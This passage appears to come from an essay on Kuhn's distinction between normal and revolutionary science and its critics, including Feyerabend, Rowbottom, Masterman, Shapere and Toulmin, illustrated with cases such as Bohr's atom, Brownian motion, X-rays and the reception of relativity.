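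Kuhn wanted scientists to differ in how much failure they tolerate, and he argued that a fixed level for everyone would do harm. Most judgements that a theory has failed turn out to be wrong. If all scientists gave up on a theory at the same moment, nobody would be left to show that it could explain the anomaly after all, but there would be no revolutions if nobody ever gave up on one.

This explains how a community can manage without a rule, and it makes Watkins's unknown level less of a problem. But it also means that a crisis need not begin on any particular date. The crisis begins earlier for impatient scientists, who may already be looking for a new theory while the rest carry on with normal research. The succession claim can then be only roughly true, as a description of what most members of a specialty are doing.

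### Bohr's correction to Darwin

Kuhn's best example of how a revolution can start was Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Imre Lakatos had written that Bohr began with a deep problem in Ernest Rutherford's model, in which electrons surround a small nucleus. According to the accepted theory of electromagnetism, circling electrons should radiate away their energy, and the atom should collapse. Kuhn replied that Bohr had instead set out to improve a calculation. Physicists had known of the problem for some time, and it affected most older models as well.

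Charles Galton Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, made the calculation, which concerned the energy that alpha particles lose as they pass through matter. According to the Danish magazine Aktuel Naturvidenskab (2013), Darwin counted only the cases in which a particle enters an atom. Bohr knew from optics that a light wave can set an atom's electrons moving without knocking them out, and at atomic distances an alpha particle's electric field is far stronger than a light wave's. He worked out the energy that alpha particles lose in this way. His figure for the stopping power of air was up to twice Darwin's, and it depended differently on the particle's speed.

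While doing this work, Kuhn wrote, Bohr was surprised to find that Rutherford's atom was also mechanically unstable, so that a slight disturbance would break up the arrangement of electrons even if they did not radiate. He stabilised it with an extra rule modelled on Planck's quantum hypothesis. The rule then seemed to explain why chemical properties recur in the periodic table, which he had not been trying to explain. His atom still had only its lowest energy state, and he was not yet interested in the light that atoms emit. That changed when he tried to reconcile his model with an apparently incompatible one by J. W. Nicholson and came across Balmer's formula for the visible lines of hydrogen:

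1/λ = *R*(1/2² − 1/*n*²), with *n* = 3, 4, 5 and so on.

Here λ is the wavelength and *R* a constant. Bohr could now interpret each line as the light given off when an electron drops from the *n*th permitted orbit to the second. The formula has this form if the energy of the *n*th orbit is proportional to −1/*n*².

Bohr's route to his theory creates difficulties for both sides of the London debate. He reached a revolutionary theory by working on a puzzle in normal science, which Watkins had said was impossible on Kuhn's account. But by Kuhn's own telling, Bohr built the theory in stages rather than all at once, keeping much of the old mechanics while adding a rule that contradicted it. He was therefore trying out parts of a new framework before he was free of the old one.

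The case is strong evidence against the claim that revolutionary work can be recognized in advance. When Bohr began the project, he was a young physicist using a familiar method to correct a colleague's numerical estimate of energy loss. Nothing in a description of the project at that time would have suggested a new theory of the atom.

A reader who also knew Bohr might have been less surprised. Bohr had foreseen the need for quantum theory in his 1911 dissertation on the electron theory of metals, according to Science News' *When the atom went quantum*. Heilbron, in *Bohr's first theories of the atom*, describes his method as finding the places where a theory fails and exploiting them, even if that meant giving up ordinary concepts. Kuhn called the original puzzle "entirely normal", but he acknowledged that Bohr could not have stabilised the atom as he did without knowing of the crisis that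 Planck had brought into physics. Someone who considered Bohr and the state of physics as well as the puzzle could reasonably have thought a surprise more likely than usual, but could not have known that it would come from a correction to Darwin's paper.

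## Feyerabend on loyalty to theories alongside rivalry between them

Kuhn thought that scientists could leave the search for new theories until their work on ordinary puzzles ran into trouble. Paul Feyerabend thought that scientists had never waited for such trouble and shouldn't. In *Consolations for the Specialist*, he argued that some scientists defend established theories while others invent rivals to them, and that both activities go on all the time. If he was right, the periods of normal science that Kuhn described may never have existed.

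Feyerabend stated his view as two principles. *Tenacity* is the advice to choose the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it, even if it runs into considerable difficulties. *Proliferation* is the advice to invent and develop alternatives to a theory, even when that theory seems fully justified. He credited Kuhn with seeing the value of tenacity and Popper with seeing the value of argument between alternatives. He took from Lakatos the idea that tenacity and proliferation are always present together.

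### Why tenacity needs rivals

Feyerabend thought tenacity was reasonable because theories can improve until they explain the facts that seemed to refute them. Experiments can also mislead. When Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, which had looked for signs of the earth's motion through the ether, he got a result that conflicted with relativity, and physicists took about twenty-five years to explain it satisfactorily. Tests also depend on other sciences, which may lag behind the theory being tested. To test Copernicus's system with a telescope, an astronomer needed to know how the atmosphere affects light, how bodies behave on a moving earth and how the eye sees through lenses.

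But if scientists may keep a theory in spite of contrary facts, they need some other reason to give it up. Feyerabend answered that a rival theory can make the difficulties more obvious and also promise to solve them. Under the principle of tenacity, scientists should then switch to the rival, because it has become the more promising theory.

Feyerabend used this argument against Kuhn, who had defended concentration on a single paradigm partly because it eventually brings the paradigm down. Kuhn had also said that scientists reject a theory only when they have an alternative, that alternatives magnify anomalies, and that every paradigm has anomalies throughout its history. Feyerabend asked why scientists should not "start proliferating at once" if rival theories help so much to bring a paradigm down and there are always anomalies for them to magnify.

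Feyerabend's argument shows that Kuhn's account needs rival theories at some point, but not that an early rival is as useful as a late one. Kuhn believed that scientists must first use a theory in detail to find out where it fails, and Feyerabend's premises don't rule that out.

Feyerabend also objected that Kuhn could not show that revolutions are desirable. He argued that if successive paradigms are incommensurable, nobody can say that the later one is better. Kuhn answered in Lakatos and Musgrave that later theories are better tools for solving puzzles, for instance because they predict more accurately, but he would not say that they come closer to the truth.

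### Three approaches to physics

Feyerabend's main historical case was physics in the second third of the nineteenth century, though his examples run into the early twentieth. In his account, physicists had three incompatible paradigms. The mechanical approach explained phenomena by the motions of bodies and included the kinetic theory, in which heat is the motion of molecules. The phenomenological theory of heat related measurable quantities such as temperature and pressure without assuming anything about what matter is made of. The field theory of Faraday and Maxwell described electricity and magnetism as conditions spread through space, and Heinrich Hertz later freed it from its mechanical models.

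Special relativity came from a conflict between Maxwell's theory and Newton's mechanics, which a physicist who used only one of the two would not have encountered. Maxwell's equations give light in empty space a single speed, *c*. In Newton's mechanics, an observer who chases a light wave at speed *v* should find it moving away at only *c* − *v*, so the equations could hold only for observers at rest in the ether. In 1905 Einstein kept the equations for all observers in uniform motion and changed the mechanics.

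Feyerabend's favourite example was Brownian motion, the constant jiggling of tiny grains in water, which the botanist Robert Brown described in the late 1820s. According to the second law of the phenomenological theory, nothing can keep turning the heat of surroundings at a single temperature into work. A jiggling grain seems to do this on a minute scale. Yet, as Gillies (2023) recounts in *Feyerabend's Criticisms of Kuhn*, nobody recognised it as a refutation until physicists had developed the kinetic theory. Feyerabend held that nobody could have. With the kinetic theory, Einstein could calculate how far a grain should drift:

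⟨*x*²⟩ = *RTt*/(3π*ηrN*).

Here ⟨*x*²⟩ is the average squared distance travelled in one direction in time *t*, *T* is the temperature, *η* the viscosity of the water, *r* the radius of the grain, *R* the gas constant and *N* the number of molecules in a mole. Physicists who did not believe in molecules would have had little reason to measure this quantity.

Quantum theory began with the study of light given off by hot bodies, which required combining wave optics, thermodynamics and mechanics. These subjects did not fit together. The mechanical theory of heat implied that every possible vibration of light in a heated box had the same average energy. Because there is no limit to how short the waves can be, the total energy would then be infinite. Feyerabend concluded that this research would have collapsed if every physicist had kept the subjects apart.

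Feyerabend granted that most physicists may have kept solving puzzles, perhaps even through the revolutions, but he thought a minority of critics was responsible for the progress. He therefore replaced Kuhn's alternating periods with a *normal component* and a *philosophical component* that exist side by side. He argued that revolutions look like special periods because the normal component is so large that everyone notices when it changes. Resistance from the normal component is also strongest when a change is near, which draws attention to the critics.

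Kuhn accepted this history but replied, as he had about theories of matter, that different specialties can use different tools while each does normal science. Gillies agrees. He argues that mechanics, heat and electrodynamics were different subjects, and that Feyerabend needed an example of a rival challenging the ruling paradigm within one of them.

This defence is weakest for heat, since the kinetic and phenomenological theories covered the same phenomena. Gillies replies that physicists introduced the kinetic theory to explain the laws of heat more deeply, not to overthrow them. That may be true of their intentions, but the two theories still disagreed about whether the second law has exceptions. The defence also requires physicists to have worked across specialties, since otherwise the conflicts that led to relativity and quantum theory would not have come to light. Kuhn allowed for this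 by saying that the ablest scientists often belong to several communities and adjust their thinking as they move between them. Maxwell, for example, worked on both the kinetic theory and electrodynamics. The case is therefore good evidence that the leading physicists did not think within a single paradigm, but it does not show that their specialties had no normal periods.

Feyerabend also suggested that normal periods cannot have lasted long or covered large fields. Gillies gives a strong counterexample from astronomy, where nearly everyone worked within Newtonian mechanics from about 1700 to 1900. This work led to the discovery of Neptune, whose position astronomers calculated from small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus.

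Even so, some leading figures tried to change the law of gravity. Before Clairaut found the mathematical error behind the problem of the moon's orbit, he had himself proposed adding a term to Newton's law, so that the attraction between two bodies at distance *r* would vary as

1/*r*² + *b*/*r*⁴,

with *b* a small constant. In the 1770s Leonhard Euler proposed another extra term to explain a slow change in the moon's motion, which Pierre-Simon Laplace explained without it in 1787. Gillies counts these as the only two challenges in two centuries. That count is too low, because some astronomers also tried to explain Mercury's orbit by changing the inverse-square law slightly, as Rowbottom notes in *Beyond Kuhn*. All these proposals would have left most of Newton's theory standing. Astronomy did have a very long normal period, then, but its members occasionally proliferated on a small scale.

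### Kuhn on when to criticise

Kuhn thought he and his critics disagreed only about research strategy. They wanted scientists to always criticise theories and invent alternatives, while he wanted mature sciences to do so only on special occasions. He agreed that constant criticism suits philosophy, the arts and young sciences such as chemistry before the mid-eighteenth century. But once a field has a theory that predicts reliably and suggests its own improvements, he argued, its members learn more by using the theory than by attacking it. They can study nature in far greater detail, and eventually learn from that detail where criticism would be useful.

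Feyerabend had met social scientists who hoped to turn their subject into a science by settling on one theory and discouraging speculation. Kuhn replied that they had badly misunderstood him.

They also disagreed about David Bohm, a physicist who in 1952 proposed an alternative to standard quantum mechanics in which particles always have definite positions. Feyerabend remembered Kuhn criticising Bohm for disturbing the uniformity of quantum theory. Kuhn remembered saying that he shared Bohm's discontent but thought Bohm was almost certain to fail, because nobody would resolve quantum theory's paradoxes without connecting them to a concrete technical puzzle. Physicists still disagree about those paradoxes, but Bohm's work helped lead John Bell to his 1964 theorem, which made part of the dispute testable, so criticism that began without a technical puzzle was still useful.

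Einstein's long search for a consistent quantum theory is a better test of Kuhn's strategy. The puzzles that occupied most other physicists led to matrix mechanics, the first version of quantum mechanics. Wave mechanics, the version Erwin Schrödinger published in 1926, had a different origin. Kuhn wrote that its central equation would not have emerged when and as it did if Einstein had stopped being dissatisfied with the old theory.

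This history supports Feyerabend's view that loyalty to theories and rivalry between them exist at the same time. For more than a decade a critic worked alongside a majority doing normal science, and each contributed to a successful new theory. The history also supports Kuhn on method, because Einstein made progress by connecting his discontent to technical puzzles about fluctuations in radiation. Kuhn added that Einstein found no equivalent puzzles after 1925.

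### Dogmatists and critics in one community

In *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*, Rowbottom (2011) argues that Kuhn and Popper each started from how one scientist should behave and then asked all scientists to behave that way. He proposes instead that different members of a group perform different functions at the same time. Some solve puzzles and some imagine new theories, while others attack theories, defend them or judge the results.

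A group can examine all its beliefs critically even if every member is dogmatic about something. Rowbottom imagines two scientists who will defend contradictory theories until they die. Each looks for faults in the other's theory and for ways to rescue their own. A less committed scientist might give up before finding one. Alone, the two would argue forever, but a third scientist can judge between them, even one who is dogmatic about something unrelated.

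Rowbottom is a little unfair to Kuhn, who also valued differences between the members of a group. But Kuhn did not want any of them to attack a theory while it was succeeding. Rowbottom wants some members to do this at all times, and credits Feyerabend with the suggestion. Rowbottom leaves open how many such critics a group needs, since the number depends on the abilities of its members and the state of their science.

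In *Beyond Kuhn*, Rowbottom adds that a community can manage with a *partial paradigm*, for instance shared methods and values but no shared theory. Astronomers could agree on how to measure the brightness of stars while disagreeing about what stars are. Several partial paradigms can overlap in one field, and scientists can replace the parts that fail while keeping the rest.

He also argues that normal and extraordinary science lie on a continuum. Kuhn accepted that a paradigm can have different versions, but did not explain how different two versions must be before they count as separate paradigms. Frameworks can resemble each other to any degree, and Rowbottom finds it implausible that one small change could turn a version of the old paradigm into a new one.

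This is a more direct attack on the kind claim than anything in Feyerabend's essay. Kuhn could answer that the distinction depends on whether a community has dropped something basic, not on how similar the two frameworks are overall. Changing one basic law might be enough, even if most methods stay the same. But then he needs a way to tell which commitments are basic, and if that is also a matter of degree, Rowbottom's problem returns. Rowbottom offers his account mainly as advice on how to organise science. He does not provide the historical series of gradually larger changes that would refute the kind claim.

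Rowbottom also questions Kuhn's claim that scientists must be committed to a paradigm to investigate nature in great detail. He imagines captive scientists who think a framework is stupid but solve its puzzles because their captors threaten them with punishment. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that scientists can use a framework without believing in it.

### Modelling the division of labour

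Philosophers have used simulations to study whether communities benefit from disagreement. Kevin Zollman developed some of the earliest and most influential models. *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More?* (2017) reports his finding that a scientific community can sometimes do better if its members communicate less.

In these models, scientists choose between methods whose success rates they don't know. Each scientist tries the method that currently looks best, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. If everyone sees everyone else's results, a run of bad luck with the better method can persuade them all to drop it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. With fewer connections, the bad results spread more slowly and some scientists keep trying the better method. Stubborn initial beliefs can have a similar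 effect, though a community that is both stubborn and poorly connected may fail to agree at all. In later models, the advantage of sparse networks depends heavily on the assumptions, while the benefit of some temporary diversity is more robust.

Zollman's result gives Feyerabend only limited support. The diversity helps by delaying agreement until the scientists have enough evidence, and after that they do best to settle on one method. This is close to Kuhn's account of how a young science matures. But the model fixes the methods from the start, so it can't show whether a community that has settled on one should keep inventing others.

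Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, built a model with Feyerabend's pluralism in mind. Their simulated chemists measure how far a substance burns, how much gas it takes up and how its mass changes. A *pluralist* chemist keeps both the phlogiston theory and the oxygen theory in mind, with a separate set of estimates for each and a degree of support for each. A *monist* has only one set of estimates and no rival theories to choose between. Apart from the effects of communication, each observation changes a pluralist's relative support for the theories by the rule

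new odds for oxygen = old odds × *p*(observation | oxygen)/*p*(observation | phlogiston),

where the *p* terms measure how strongly each theory had led the chemist to expect that observation.

In one experiment, sixteen pluralists who can all communicate with one another first observe that burning reduces mass, and they come to favour phlogiston. From round 80, burning increases mass instead. Their support for phlogiston persists for a while because the new evidence has to outweigh the earlier evidence. They then become uncertain before coming to favour oxygen. Monists who see such a change only adjust their estimates.

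The model fits Feyerabend's explanation of why revolutions are noticeable, because the community goes through a distinct period of doubt even though its members had both theories in mind from the beginning. However, the doubt begins because the modellers changed how nature behaves, whereas real metals had always gained weight when roasted. Nobody in the model invents a theory, so it does not test Feyerabend's claim that new rival theories reveal hidden anomalies.

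Another experiment tests what chemists need to tell each other to reach agreement. Eight attend only to gas uptake and eight only to mass, and this time the mass increases throughout. When they share their estimates under each theory but not which theory they favour, the gas group prefers phlogiston and the mass group oxygen. When they also share which theory they favour, both groups come to favour oxygen. Rival schools can therefore persist in one field even when their members communicate, which is a problem for the monopoly claim if real scientists behave the same way.

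### Periods or people

If a scientific community always contains critics, normal and revolutionary science do not strictly succeed each other, because some members question the community's foundations while others solve puzzles. A looser version of the succession claim could still be true if the proportion of critics rises sharply before a revolution and falls afterwards. Feyerabend had no figures to show that the proportion stays constant. He argued only that a small minority can matter more than its size suggests.

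Feyerabend places part of Kuhn's divide between groups of scientists rather than between periods and, if anything, makes it sharper. He thought that critics change their minds because of arguments, while the normal majority may change because an influential scientist has died or because the young can't be bothered to follow their elders. Because this contrast assumes that normal and critical work differ in kind, it cannot count against the claim that they do.

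Scientists are also hard to sort this way. Einstein used technical puzzles to pursue his doubts about fundamentals, and Bohr reached a new theory of the atom while correcting a calculation. Rowbottom's division by function is easier to defend because one scientist can perform several functions, even within a single project.

The divide between normal and revolutionary science is still partly a divide between periods. Feyerabend described a revolution as the outward sign of a change in the normal component, and such a change can be dated at least roughly. Some physicists criticised classical mechanics for decades before the majority stopped treating it as fundamental in the early twentieth century. The succession claim is therefore false if it means that scientists criticise foundations only at certain times, but it may be roughly true of when communities replace them.

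## The many meanings of paradigm

A historian has to know what counts as a foundation before saying when a community has replaced its foundations. Kuhn's answer was the paradigm, but he used that word for a belief about what matter is, a textbook, a piece of laboratory equipment and a solved problem. A discovery can overturn one of these without changing the others, so whether it was a revolution may depend on which one the historian means.

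### Masterman's count

Margaret Masterman, who worked on computers and language at the Cambridge Language Research Unit, was supposed to speak about Kuhn's work at the London colloquium but fell ill with hepatitis. She compiled a subject index to his book in her hospital bed. In *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970), she listed twenty-one senses in which Kuhn used "paradigm" and thought there might be more. A paradigm could be a scientific achievement, an analogy, a source of tools, a way of seeing or a set of political institutions.

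Masterman's count of senses is a little inflated. For example, when Kuhn wrote that a crisis weakens the role of paradigms much as it weakens that of political institutions, he was comparing the two, not defining either. Masterman allowed that some senses might explain others, and she sorted them into three groups. A *metaphysical paradigm* is a set of beliefs or a whole view of the world. A *sociological paradigm* is a recognised achievement together with the habits of research that follow from it. An *artefact paradigm* is something researchers can use to solve puzzles, such as an instrument, a textbook or a working analogy.

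Masterman was on Kuhn's side, though people often cite her count as an attack on him. She called normal science a "crashingly obvious fact" to anyone who does research, and thought this was why working scientists were reading Kuhn instead of Popper. She complained that Kuhn's philosophical critics had noticed only metaphysical paradigms, because they did not take normal science seriously.

Margaret Masterman considered the artefact sense primary, since nobody can solve a puzzle with a world view alone. She also found the sociological sense circular, because a paradigm defined as an established achievement cannot explain how researchers produced that achievement. She argued that researchers in a new field start with a trick that works and the insight that it applies to their subject, and that the theory usually comes much later. Her best example was the genetic code, where biologists applied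 a familiar picture of language, with its letters, words and punctuation, to the chemistry of the cell.

On this reading, Popper's and Watkins's objections to closed minds are much weaker, because researchers can use the same tool without holding the same beliefs. The reading also gives a narrower account of incommensurability. Masterman thought that crude analogies cannot be compared directly, and asked how anyone could compare "man, the paragon of animals" with "man, that wolf". But once scientists express their analogies mathematically, they can compare the mathematics. A change of paradigm may therefore replace the guiding picture completely while the equations of the old and new theories remain comparable.

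Masterman also thought that Kuhn had failed to distinguish several conditions a field can be in. In *non-paradigm science*, people collect whatever facts are easy to get and argue about fundamentals, and she saw little difference between this and philosophy. In *multiple-paradigm science*, each technique defines a small area in which researchers solve puzzles successfully, but they still disagree about the field as a whole. She placed psychology, the social sciences and the information sciences of her day in this category. *Dual-paradigm science* is the crisis before a revolution, when two paradigms compete.

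Multiple-paradigm science is hard to reconcile with either the monopoly claim or the succession claim, because its scientists do normal research and dispute fundamentals during the same years. Masterman avoided the difficulty by treating each small area as its own field. But she admitted that only hindsight can distinguish a new line of research from the start of a whole new science, which forms when several such lines converge. Her admission counts against the advance-recognition claim, and it carries more weight because she defended normal science.

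### Shapere's objection

The philosopher Dudley Shapere had already criticized the breadth of the word more harshly in his 1964 review of the book. He objected that Kuhn had stretched "paradigm" to cover anything that helps scientists do their work, so it was no surprise that every scientific tradition turned out to have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* gives the review as an example of the hostile reception the book had from philosophers.

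The term is also so broad that it is hard to tell when scientists are changing a paradigm and when they are only *articulating* it, Kuhn's word for making a paradigm more precise and extending it to new cases. Shapere pointed out that Newton, Lagrange, Hertz and others are usually said to have produced versions of one classical mechanics, even though some versions treat forces as basic and others energy. Kuhn offered no way to decide whether these physicists had articulated one paradigm or adopted several. Shapere concluded that articulating a paradigm and changing it differ only in degree, as do normal science and revolution. He added that discontent and debate over fundamentals, which Kuhn listed as symptoms of crisis, are present to some extent throughout the history of science.

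Rowbottom's later argument about versions of a paradigm raises the same problem. Kuhn could reply, as with his swans and geese, that a boundary needs no definition, but he granted that this holds only while nothing lies in between. Hertz's version of classical mechanics looks like an intermediate case. It removed force from the basic concepts but kept the motions that physicists calculated for ordinary bodies. Hertz therefore changed the paradigm if a paradigm is a view of what the world contains, but hardly changed it if a paradigm is a way of solving problems about moving bodies. One such case does not refute the claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind, but it shows that the claim has no definite content until Kuhn says which commitments are basic.

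### Kuhn's repair

In a 1969 postscript for a new edition of his book, Kuhn called Masterman's and Shapere's criticisms particularly cogent. He counted twenty-two senses of "paradigm" and blamed most of them on inconsistent style. Newton's laws, for example, were sometimes a paradigm and sometimes only part of one. He thought editing could remove all but two.

The broad sense covered everything that the members of a specialty share and that explains why they communicate easily and mostly agree. Kuhn renamed this the *disciplinary matrix* and described four of its components:

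- *Symbolic generalizations* are the formulas or laws that members use without question, such as *f* = *ma*, which relates force, mass and acceleration.
- *Models* range from useful comparisons, such as treating gas molecules as tiny billiard balls, to beliefs about what exists, such as that heat is the motion of a body's parts.
- *Values* include accuracy, simplicity and consistency. Einstein and Bohr both valued consistency, but Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory intolerable, while Bohr expected it to sort itself out.
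- *Exemplars* are solved problems that show students and researchers how to solve others.

The exemplar was the narrow sense, and Kuhn considered it the deeper of the two. Students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly and then could not do the problems at the end. According to Kuhn, they lack the ability to see a new problem as like one they have already solved. The formula *f* = *ma* is only a sketch of a law, and it takes a different form in each situation. For a body falling freely through a distance *s* it becomes

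*mg* = *m* d²*s*/d*t*²,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum of length *l* at an angle *θ* it becomes

*mg* sin *θ* = −*ml* d²*θ*/d*t*².

A student who has worked through such cases can write down a suitable version for a system no textbook has covered. Researchers learn in the same way. Galileo found that a ball rolling down one slope gains just enough speed to climb to its original height on another, and he came to see a pendulum as similar. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid swinging body as a collection of Galileo's simple pendulums. Daniel Bernoulli treated water flowing from a hole in a tank as if it were Huygens's pendulum, which gave him the speed of the jet.

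Kuhn developed this idea in *Second Thoughts on Paradigms* (1974), where a father teaches his son to tell swans, geese and ducks apart by pointing to birds and correcting his mistakes. Kuhn also conceded in the paper that the competing schools of a young science have paradigms of their own, so several paradigms can compete for a long time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. In the postscript, he had already written that a field has paradigms before it matures and then acquires a new sort, which supplies challenging puzzles and assures researchers that a clever enough person will solve them. He still thought that rival schools were rare in mature sciences and that one of them usually won quickly. The monopoly claim therefore no longer followed from the meaning of "paradigm" and became a claim about how scientific communities usually develop, which historians can check.

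The repair did less for the boundary of a revolution. The postscript defines a revolution as a certain sort of reconstruction of a group's commitments, without saying which components of the matrix have to change. But Kuhn also made a more precise suggestion. Some generalizations only report how things behave. When physicists learned that the heat produced by a current is

*H* = *RI*²,

they already knew what heat (*H*), resistance (*R*) and current (*I*) were. Ohm's law, *I* = *V*/*R*, where *V* is the voltage, was different. Kuhn held that it could not have been true if "current" and "resistance" had kept their old meanings, and that this was why it met such strong opposition. A law of this sort partly defines its own terms. Scientists can correct an ordinary law a piece at a time, but they cannot do that with a definition. Kuhn suspected that every revolution abandons some generalization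 that had partly served as a definition.

This would give content to the claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind, because revising a definition is different in kind from correcting a measurement. But Kuhn also wrote that most such generalizations are part law and part definition, and that the balance shifts over time. If a formula can be more or less of a definition, then the change involved in giving it up can be more or less revolutionary, and Shapere's objection applies again.

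### X-rays in three senses

The discovery of X-rays shows how much the choice between senses of "paradigm" can matter. An electric discharge in a glass tube with most of the air pumped out produces streams called cathode rays. After Roentgen saw his screen glow in November 1895, he spent seven weeks establishing that something travelled from the tube in straight lines, cast shadows and, unlike cathode rays, did not bend near a magnet. He concluded that it was at least somewhat like light.

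If a paradigm is a view of the world, the discovery of X-rays was normal science. As Kuhn acknowledged, physicists already accepted visible, infrared and ultraviolet radiation, and nothing in their theories ruled out another kind. In principle, they could have accepted X-rays as chemists accepted a new element that filled a gap in the periodic table.

The discovery of X-rays looks more like a revolution if a paradigm is a set of research habits. Lord Kelvin at first called X-rays an elaborate hoax, and Kuhn explained such reactions by what physicists had taken for granted in their laboratories. Many of them used tubes like Röntgen's, so they must have been producing the rays for years without knowing it. At least one had seen a screen glow and not pursued it, and fogged photographic plates had puzzled William Crookes. For Kuhn, the resulting changes in laboratory procedure, such as shielding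 familiar apparatus with lead, amounted to a small revolution. A sceptic could call the shielding a precaution added to an otherwise unchanged practice, and the sociological sense of "paradigm" does not specify how many habits must change to make a revolution.

In the artefact sense, the discovery of X-rays looks more like a beginning than a replacement. Kuhn held that X-rays deprived some standard equipment of its status as a paradigm, but physicists kept using the tubes, now also as sources of the new rays. Because the rays resembled light, physicists could try a familiar model on them, which is how Masterman thought new lines of research start. If a revolution has to replace something basic rather than add to it, the discovery was not a revolution in this sense, although it did more than solve an existing puzzle.

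The stricter test Kuhn suggested in his 1969 postscript gives no reason to call the discovery a revolution, since his account of the episode mentions no law or definition that physicists had to abandon. Yet in the same postscript he insisted that revolutions happen regularly on a small scale, in communities of perhaps fewer than twenty-five people. Either some of these small revolutions fail his test, or the test applies only to larger ones.

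### Wording or boundary

Late in life Kuhn blamed himself for the confusion, telling interviewers that "paradigm" had been a perfectly good word until he "messed it up" by extending it from a model to a whole tradition. Kindi, in *Kuhn's Paradigms*, thinks he was too hard on himself. She compares an exemplar to a precedent in common law. Judges apply a precedent to cases that differ from it, rather than copying it mechanically as pupils copy the pattern of a Latin verb. Each decision adds something, and the accumulated practice eventually forms a tradition. On this view, it is natural to use one word for both the model and the tradition that grows from it.

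The history of oxygen supports her. Chemists tested the quality of air by mixing two volumes of it with one volume of nitric oxide over water and measuring what was left. Ordinary air left about one volume, and experience suggested that any other gas would leave more. Priestley and Lavoisier both tried the test on oxygen, got about one volume, and concluded that the gas was a kind of air. Kuhn observed that by trusting the procedure, they had committed themselves to assuming that no gas could behave as oxygen does. A laboratory routine can therefore commit its users to a belief about what exists, so Masterman's three senses are less separate than her grouping suggests.

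A model and the tradition that grew from it need not change at the same time. X-rays changed laboratory routines but not the accepted laws, while Hertz changed the basic concepts of mechanics but left most calculations alone. The ambiguity of "paradigm" is harmless only if all the components of a paradigm change together, because then historians who used the word in different senses would still agree about which changes were revolutions. Kuhn's own smallest examples are evidence that the components do not always change together.

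Kuhn had largely corrected his careless wording by 1969, but historians still could not use his definitions to draw a single boundary between revolutions and normal science. They can say that a particular specialty dropped a particular law, model or exemplar, and sometimes that it did so quite abruptly. The claim that normal and revolutionary science differ in kind can survive in that limited form, with a separate boundary for each component. Kuhn kept looking for a more unified criterion. As Kindi notes, he stopped using the term "disciplinary matrix" and spoke instead of a community's *lexicon*, its structured vocabulary of kinds.

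## Toulmin on small revolutions

The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin thought that Kuhn had started with a clear criterion for revolutions and then lost it. The criterion was a complete breakdown of understanding between supporters of the old and new theories. In *Does the Distinction between Normal and Revolutionary Science Hold Water?* (1970), his paper for the London colloquium, Toulmin argued that no such breakdown had ever happened, and that Kuhn's distinction collapsed without it.

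Toulmin read Kuhn as claiming that a follower of Newton and a follower of Einstein share no language or viewpoint, so neither can explain his position to the other. If that were true, historians could recognise a revolution by its absolute break with the past. But Toulmin held that no change in science has been so complete. If partial breaks also count, revolutions become very common, because perhaps every generation of scientists with original ideas is at cross-purposes with the previous one about something. Historians then have only a series of conceptual changes that differ in degree. Toulmin concluded that "revolution" might still describe some of these changes but could not explain them.

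He thought political historians had already learned this lesson. They had once written "and then there was a revolution" as if so drastic a change had no ordinary explanation. Later they noticed how much had continued. The French Revolution changed the law of inheritance only marginally, and the Russian Revolution did little to change the practice of escorting tourists. In such respects, each country after its revolution resembled its own past more than it resembled the other countries.

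The first step of the argument is fair to only part of Kuhn's book. Kuhn compared a change of paradigm to a conversion, but he also wrote that logic and experiment *alone* can never settle the choice unequivocally, which leaves room for good reasons. He had already counted small upheavals, such as the discovery of X-rays, as revolutions, so he denied Toulmin's charge that he had retreated to them under criticism. In his reply to Toulmin, he said he had meant that communication between the two sides was partial, and admitted that his book had named this problem without analysing it.

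### Physicists who changed their minds

Toulmin thought scientists could accept a framework without being dogmatic. From 1700 to 1880, he argued, physicists reasonably took Newton's dynamics as a provisional starting point, and they were always free to challenge it. He reserved the word "dogma" for the attitude of researchers who, out of respect for Newton, kept his theory that light consists of particles even after a rival theory had equally good experimental support.

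If physicists held Newton's dynamics provisionally, they should have been able to discuss replacing it. Toulmin pointed out that many physicists had careers spanning 1890 to 1930 and lived through the change from Newton to Einstein. Any breakdown in communication should therefore appear in what they said about the change. Instead, many of them could afterwards give their reasons for adopting relativity. They did not report a conversion, or say that they adopted it because Einstein was very persuasive or because their jobs depended on it.

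Toulmin's paper named none of these physicists, but historians have since studied how they received the theory. Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, reviewed this research and found many stated reasons. Max Planck liked the fact that the laws of nature were the same for all observers. Paul Langevin valued the way the theory unified different parts of physics. A. H. Bucherer disliked relativity until he measured the mass of fast electrons. According to the theory, an electron's mass at speed *v* exceeds its mass at rest by the factor

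1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²),

where *c* is the speed of light. At half the speed of light, this is an increase of about 15 per cent. Bucherer's results seemed to confirm the formula, and he changed his mind.

This is good evidence against a complete breakdown, though it does not show that the reasons compelled anyone to agree. Physicists generally thought that Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether, predicted the same increase in mass, so Bucherer's measurement could not distinguish his theory from Einstein's. Brush also reports Frank Sulloway's analysis of 308 scientists whose views on relativity are known. Age correlated with support for the theory at −0.47, so younger scientists were noticeably more likely to accept it. Toulmin contrasted changing one's mind for reasons with changing it because of causes, but both could have influenced the same person.

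The Cambridge theorists are a harder case for Toulmin. They had learned Joseph Larmor's electronic theory of matter and already used the equations that relativity uses to convert one observer's measurements into another's. Andrew Warwick, whose study Brush summarises, found that they regarded Einstein's work as a minor philosophical comment on a result they already had. They don't seem to have taken seriously any claim that the ether did not exist. They noticed no break because they had missed much of what was new. Their example fits Kuhn's idea of partial communication and shows that historians cannot infer successful communication from a lack of complaints.

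Toulmin's more general reason for doubting that breaks are absolute was that the two sides in a scientific dispute may disagree about basic principles but share procedures for judging theories, and these procedures change more slowly than the theories. He applied this to Copernicus in 1972. Critical Rationalism's *A note on Stephen Toulmin as a critic of Kuhn* (2017) quotes him as saying that the Copernican revolution took a century and a half and involved no comparable break in intellectual methods. Like Mayo's argument about shared methods of testing, this counts against the claim that everything changes together in a revolution, but not against the claim that scientists sometimes replace a basic theory, which Toulmin accepted.

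### Catastrophes in geology

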